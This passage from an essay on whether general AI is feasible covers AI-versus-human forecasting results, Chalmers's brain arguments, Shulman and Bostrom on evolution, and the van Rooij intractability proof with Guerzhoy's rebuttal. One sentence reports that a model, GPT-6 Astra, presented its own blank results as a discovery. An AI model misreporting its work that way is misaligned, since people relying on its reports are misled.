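On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means, for example, that the professionals gave a probability of 70 per cent to what happened and the bots gave it 57 per cent. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 69.8 per cent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

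An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to anyone, for the first time on 5 September 2026. AI also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, who forecast things like the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup covers only four months. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) retracts his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

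AI has one advantage in meeting Kahneman and Klein's second condition. A person who forecasts an election a year ahead has to wait a year for feedback, and can't practice on past elections whose winners they remember. A developer can give a bot only the news up to some past date, have it forecast events whose outcomes are already known, change its instructions and repeat the exercise as often as necessary.

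### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts is unavoidable and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy.

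Such a limit would leave little room for a superhuman forecaster. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. The difference is so small that it would take a great many questions to show that the perfect forecaster is better.

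Taken literally, the prediction has held so far. The Metaculus professionals are a trained team, and the bots have tied with them but not beaten them. The cup is weaker evidence against the prediction, because its entrants compete individually and many have no special training. But the bots are much closer to disproving it than they were in 2025, when the professionals were far ahead. Two close seasons are too few to show whether the bots will level off near the human score or go on to win by a clear margin. If they level off, Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right about the limit. If they win clearly, people were further from that limit than they seemed.

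A tie is awkward for Gigerenzer regardless of later results, because elections and epidemics are unstable and language models are among the most complex algorithms. However, forecasting contests leave out part of the large-world problem, because somebody has already written the question and listed the possible answers. A forecaster asked whether a state will restrict data centres doesn't have to think of that possibility first. In Savage's example, nobody had told the family that the road might be closed.

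### Where people may still have an advantage

People may need fewer examples. By the age of 13, a child has heard or read at most about 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion fragments of text, over 100,000 times as much. A teenager learns to drive in dozens of hours. This is strong evidence that people learn more efficiently from scratch, though children also see and touch things, and evolution prepared their brains. The difference is much smaller once a model has been trained. The best models now learn unfamiliar computer games in fewer actions than a typical person.

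It is harder to say whether people are quicker than AI to notice that a situation is new. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as a mark of real expertise and mention doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar category. Engineers and weather forecasters also tend to refuse questions outside their field. AI has sometimes failed badly at this, as when GPT-6 Astra wrote a report that presented its own blank results as a discovery. But these are separate observations, and nobody gave the doctors and the models the same test. Trained people also miss signs that a situation is new. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the American navy's most advanced ships, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

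Kahneman and Klein also think people should monitor any algorithm that replaces human judgement, in case conditions change. They admit that this often works badly, because people become less alert once an algorithm makes the decisions.

People may also be better than AI at predicting what would follow from an event, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year ago, and that specialists believe they still trail the best superforecasters. The specialists are still preparing a test, so their view is an informed guess for now.

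People can also use common sense to recover from surprises. When Waymo's cars stopped at dark junctions in San Francisco, human drivers steered around them without new training, and Klein's fire commanders changed a plan that wasn't going to work. These examples are persuasive, but people remember clever recoveries better than ordinary failures. According to the US National Weather Service, more than half of all flood-related drownings happen when somebody drives into dangerous water, so the Waymo car in San Antonio made a mistake that human drivers make too. A fair comparison would count how often human drivers and driverless cars turn back at the same flooded road, but crash statistics don't record this.

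## Whether what is possible in theory can be built in practice

Human brains are physical objects, and nobody doubts that people have general intelligence, even though they sometimes drive into floods. Defenders of general AI infer that the laws of physics allow it. Engineers may still be unable to build it, because physics allows many things that nobody will ever make.

The debate involves four kinds of possibility:

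- Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A program that solves Turing's halting problem is logically impossible.
- It is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. A signal that travels faster than light involves no contradiction, but as far as anyone knows, physics forbids it.
- It is technically possible if people can make it with methods they have or could realistically develop. A crewed flight to another star breaks no law of physics, but nobody knows how to carry one out.
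- It is economically possible if somebody will pay for it. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, and then the airlines retired it because it no longer paid.

"Possible in principle" covers logical and physical possibility, while "feasible" covers technical and economic possibility. Anything logically impossible is also impossible in the other three senses, and anything a company already sells at a profit is possible in all four. It is a mistake to reason in the opposite direction and conclude that a machine cannot exist because it is expensive, or that somebody will soon build it because the idea contains no contradiction.

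| Argument | Level | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The no-free-lunch theorems | Logical | Whether one learner can master the problems this world contains |
| Legg and Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI | Logical | Whether a real computer can do anything similar |
| Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit | Physical | How far above the minimum a general machine would be |
| Landgrebe and Smith's missing equations for the brain | Technical | Whether a machine needs such equations |
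| The failure of Google Flu Trends | Technical | Whether other complex models can do better |
| Dettmers's figures on chips | Technical and economic | How much computing general AI needs |
| Floor markers that cost less than cameras | Economic | Whether the cameras would work |

Dettmers confused cost with possibility when he counted jobs that are not worth automating as evidence against AGI. Some defenders of general AI make the opposite mistake of treating a proof that something exists as evidence that it can be built. Landgrebe and Smith report that these defenders appeal to the universal approximation theorems, according to which a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes. If some function describes intelligent behaviour, then a network that approximates it exists mathematically. But the theorems don't give the size of that network or a way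 to find its parameters, so they don't show that anyone could build it.

### Chalmers's arguments from the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument from the brain its most careful form. He distinguished human-level AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from AI that surpasses the most intelligent person. His emulation argument has three premises:

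1. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

By emulation he means a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. His evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, without miracles.
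2. If evolution could do this, people can produce human-level AI before long.

The idea is that evolution had no foresight, so engineers who do should be able to get there much faster.

According to both arguments, there will be human-level AI within centuries unless something prevents people from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He expected the main difficulty to be finding the right algorithms rather than building fast enough computers.

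The second premise of the emulation argument is the doubtful one, because it moves from physical to technical possibility. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes. Even if so, the simulation might need more computing power than will ever be available, as the energy demand of the Blue Brain simulation suggests. Chalmers also cites the steady progress of neuroscience, which is better support for a technical claim but much less certain. Landgrebe and Smith reject even the physical claim, because they dispute the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.

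Chalmers makes a good case that the argument from the brain supports the possibility of artificial general intelligence even if the brain does something no ordinary computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, believes that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes, though the resulting intelligence might not run on today's chips. To reject the argument entirely, a critic has to claim that something non-physical controls human behaviour and that nobody could reproduce what it does. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he does not consider the matter settled.

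Other philosophers, including John Searle, object that a perfect imitation of a person might have no understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, so his argument leaves open whether computation would capture everything that matters about a mind. General AI does not require computation to capture all of this, because it is defined by what a system can learn and do.

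The brain's example is also limited because every brain known to have general intelligence has had a body and a childhood among other people. It shows that a whole person can have general intelligence, but not whether a brain alone could. Someone who accepts the argument can still agree with Dreyfus that a machine would need a body and a culture too.

### Beyond human level

Chalmers's third argument is that if an "extendible" method produces human-level AI, people will be able to extend it and the result will surpass human intelligence within decades. He calls a method of making intelligent systems extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. A learning program would probably qualify, because its makers could improve the learning rule or train it for longer. Emulation might not, because copying an average brain more faithfully wouldn't make it more intelligent.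 Sexual reproduction doesn't qualify, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children.

Chalmers then considers whether machines that surpass people would design still better machines, and so on indefinitely. This requires each gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he admits that it might not. If the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than at the start. General AI doesn't depend on this part of the argument, because a machine could be general without being able to design much better successors.

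### What evolution's success leaves open

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in the argument that making intelligence can't be extraordinarily difficult because evolution, a blind process, produced it. Anyone who wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve. They would see that evolution had succeeded there whether it succeeds on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

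How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under one theory, your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, and therefore for the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under other theories, we have to look more closely at the history of life, including abilities that evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses, for instance, evolved considerable problem-solving ability separately from apes. These cases are informative because observers could have existed without them, whereas any observers would find that their own ancestors became intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, though it doesn't rule out that intelligence is exceedingly hard to evolve.

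They also estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. They assume, erring on the high side, that all living animals have 10²⁵ neurons between them. To simulate a billion years of those neurons' activity in one year, a computer would need to do between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending partly on how detailed each simulated neuron is. Even the lowest estimate is more than ten billion times what the largest data centre of May 2026 can do, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100-equivalent chip.

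Engineers could skip much of the work. Evolution was not a search for intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether a more direct search would save five orders of magnitude or 25. Today's AI has avoided the problem by learning from text that intelligent beings had already written, a shortcut that was not available to evolution.

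### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically against that shortcut. They conclude that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data with any realistic amount of time and computing. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, and hence that human-like AI is possible in principle. But they cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, to show that this doesn't make human-like AI achievable in practice.

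They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of a situation s and a human behaviour b in that situation. The examples come from a probability distribution D and contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

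B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above that rate. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1 per cent of the time might be good enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

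Despite this very low standard, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². A method whose number of steps grows like 2ⁿ becomes impractical even for modest values of n. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that takes 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and 80,000 years at n = 101. Specifically, they argue that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

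The proof works by contradiction:

1. A researcher receives samples of strings of binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable.
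3. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The researcher could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on new ones. If any of them clearly beat the coin, a perfect program would exist, and if none did, it almost certainly would not.
4. The researcher would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems are "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but would be wrong in an enormous number of situations. They also reject building separate models of abilities such as language and reasoning and then joining them, because this would be another fast way to build human-like AI, which they have ruled out.

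### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds the mistake in the third step. He points out that D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. Dr Ingenia's method might therefore work very well on human behaviour and fail on the researcher's strings without contradiction.

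Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A person who plays chess makes legal moves, and a person who writes English mostly follows its grammar. The proof also allows distributions that don't resemble human behaviour, such as one in which somebody answers every question with digits scrambled by a cryptographic function. No learner could predict those answers in a reasonable time.

If the proof were sound, the same reasoning would show that a computer can't learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Both tasks are hard only if any relation between "pictures" and "labels" is allowed.

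Guerzhoy draws a comparison with a well-known family of logic problems. Suppose a host must seat guests at two tables while meeting a list of conditions. If every condition involves only two guests, such as "Anna and Ben must not sit together", a computer can quickly find a seating plan or show that none exists, even for a long guest list. If conditions may involve three guests, the problem is NP-hard in general. Anyone who claims that the host's problem is intractable therefore has to check which kind of conditions the host has. Van Rooij and colleagues did not make the equivalent check for human behaviour.

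Guerzhoy considers two ways to repair the proof. The first would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a proof that this behaviour is hard to learn, even for a method whose built-in preferences suit it. The second could instead be to argue that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable because people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose output looks random. But people have little working memory and usually write down the intermediate steps, which gives a learner more information. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

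His objection to the proof looks decisive, and the behaviour of language models supports it. A model that picked at random from 100,000 fragments of text would correctly guess a writer's next fragment once in 100,000 attempts. Real models are right far more often, even in passages thousands of words long. This suggests that human writing is far from the worst case, though it can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with n.

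The proof also concerns human-like AI, which differs from general AI. People can't instantly multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, so under the proof's definition, a machine that gives the right answer at once does not behave like a person. In 2026, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* restated the conclusion more strongly, predicting that the sun will die out before anybody creates general AI through machine learning. The paper relies on the 2024 proof, so Guerzhoy's objection applies to it as well.

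### How forecasts have turned out

There is no valid proof either way, so past predictions are some of the best evidence of how well people can judge what is feasible. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
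| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
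| Large effects on economic output and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but Todd thinks anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have predicted progress pretty well. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

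Claims about what AI could not do have fared badly in this period, and so have some older ones, such as Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine would hold a long, spontaneous conversation. But which forecasts fail depends on the period and on who made them. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to handle the full range of human problems within a "visible future". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine far more intelligent than any person would exist by 2000. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, recalls Elon Musk's promise of a million robotaxis in 2020. He also recalls Geoffrey Hinton's prediction, a decade ago, that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, but the number of radiologists has kept growing.

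Most of the underestimates in the table also concern tasks that a computer can score. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of its own research work. From June to October 2026, the length of task its agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than popular extrapolations had implied. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, agrees that people who said "AI will never do X" have repeatedly been wrong, but asks why economic growth and employment have changed so little. One explanation is that people overestimated how much of the economy consists of tasks like those in the tests.

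The record is still evidence about feasibility. Experts who thought AI was decades away from solving a famous mathematical problem had misjudged a technical obstacle, so their opinion that other obstacles will last for decades deserves less trust than before. However, the errors were not independent. Todd attributes many of his to one mistake, doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

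A run of underestimates also cannot show that there is no ceiling. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another grows almost identically at first but can never exceed 1,000. After five years they are at 32 and 31, and anyone who expected slower growth has underestimated both. After 15 years the values are 32,768 and 970. We can tell the two apart only with results from near the ceiling. Nobody knows where a ceiling for AI would be, if there is one, and it might lie just beyond the tasks that are easy to score.

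### Who has to support which claim

People who claim that general AI is impossible have to rule out every method that anyone could ever devise. They could do this by showing that general AI involves a contradiction or conflicts with a well-established law of physics, but not by listing failed attempts. They also have to explain why a machine could not do what a brain does, since the brain breaks no law of physics. Others can reject the claim without building general AI first. Until someone meets this standard, the claim is unjustified, even if nobody ever builds general AI.

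A claim that general AI is infeasible in practice needs less support than a claim that it is impossible in theory, as long as it specifies the methods, resources and period it covers. For example, a critic who claims that no company can train a general household robot before 2035 for less than a trillion dollars has to show how much training such a robot needs and why nobody will find a cheaper way. Evidence about today's methods isn't enough, because the claim also covers methods developed before 2035. If someone does find a cheaper way, the critic needs a new argument.

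People who say general AI is coming soon need to give evidence for it, and their critics' failure to prove it impossible doesn't count. Van Rooij and colleagues demand that anyone who calls it inevitable prove that a fast enough method exists and that they have it. That standard is reasonable for a claim that general AI is inevitable, but too strict for a claim that it is likely. The Wright brothers had no proof their aeroplane would fly, but they had tested wings in a wind tunnel and flown gliders. The equivalent for general AI would be a list of what current systems still get wrong, with evidence that each kind of failure is becoming rarer fast enough to support the prediction.

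R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying in 2026 that the company is 70 to 80 per cent of the way to AGI and will have it "within the next couple years". He expects this AGI to remain uneven but to manage almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. That excludes physical work, so it is narrower than the usual sense of general AI. Marcus replies that he has heard similar promises for a quarter of a century. Brockman's prediction has a date, so anyone can check it in 2028, unlike a prediction that general AI will arrive eventually.
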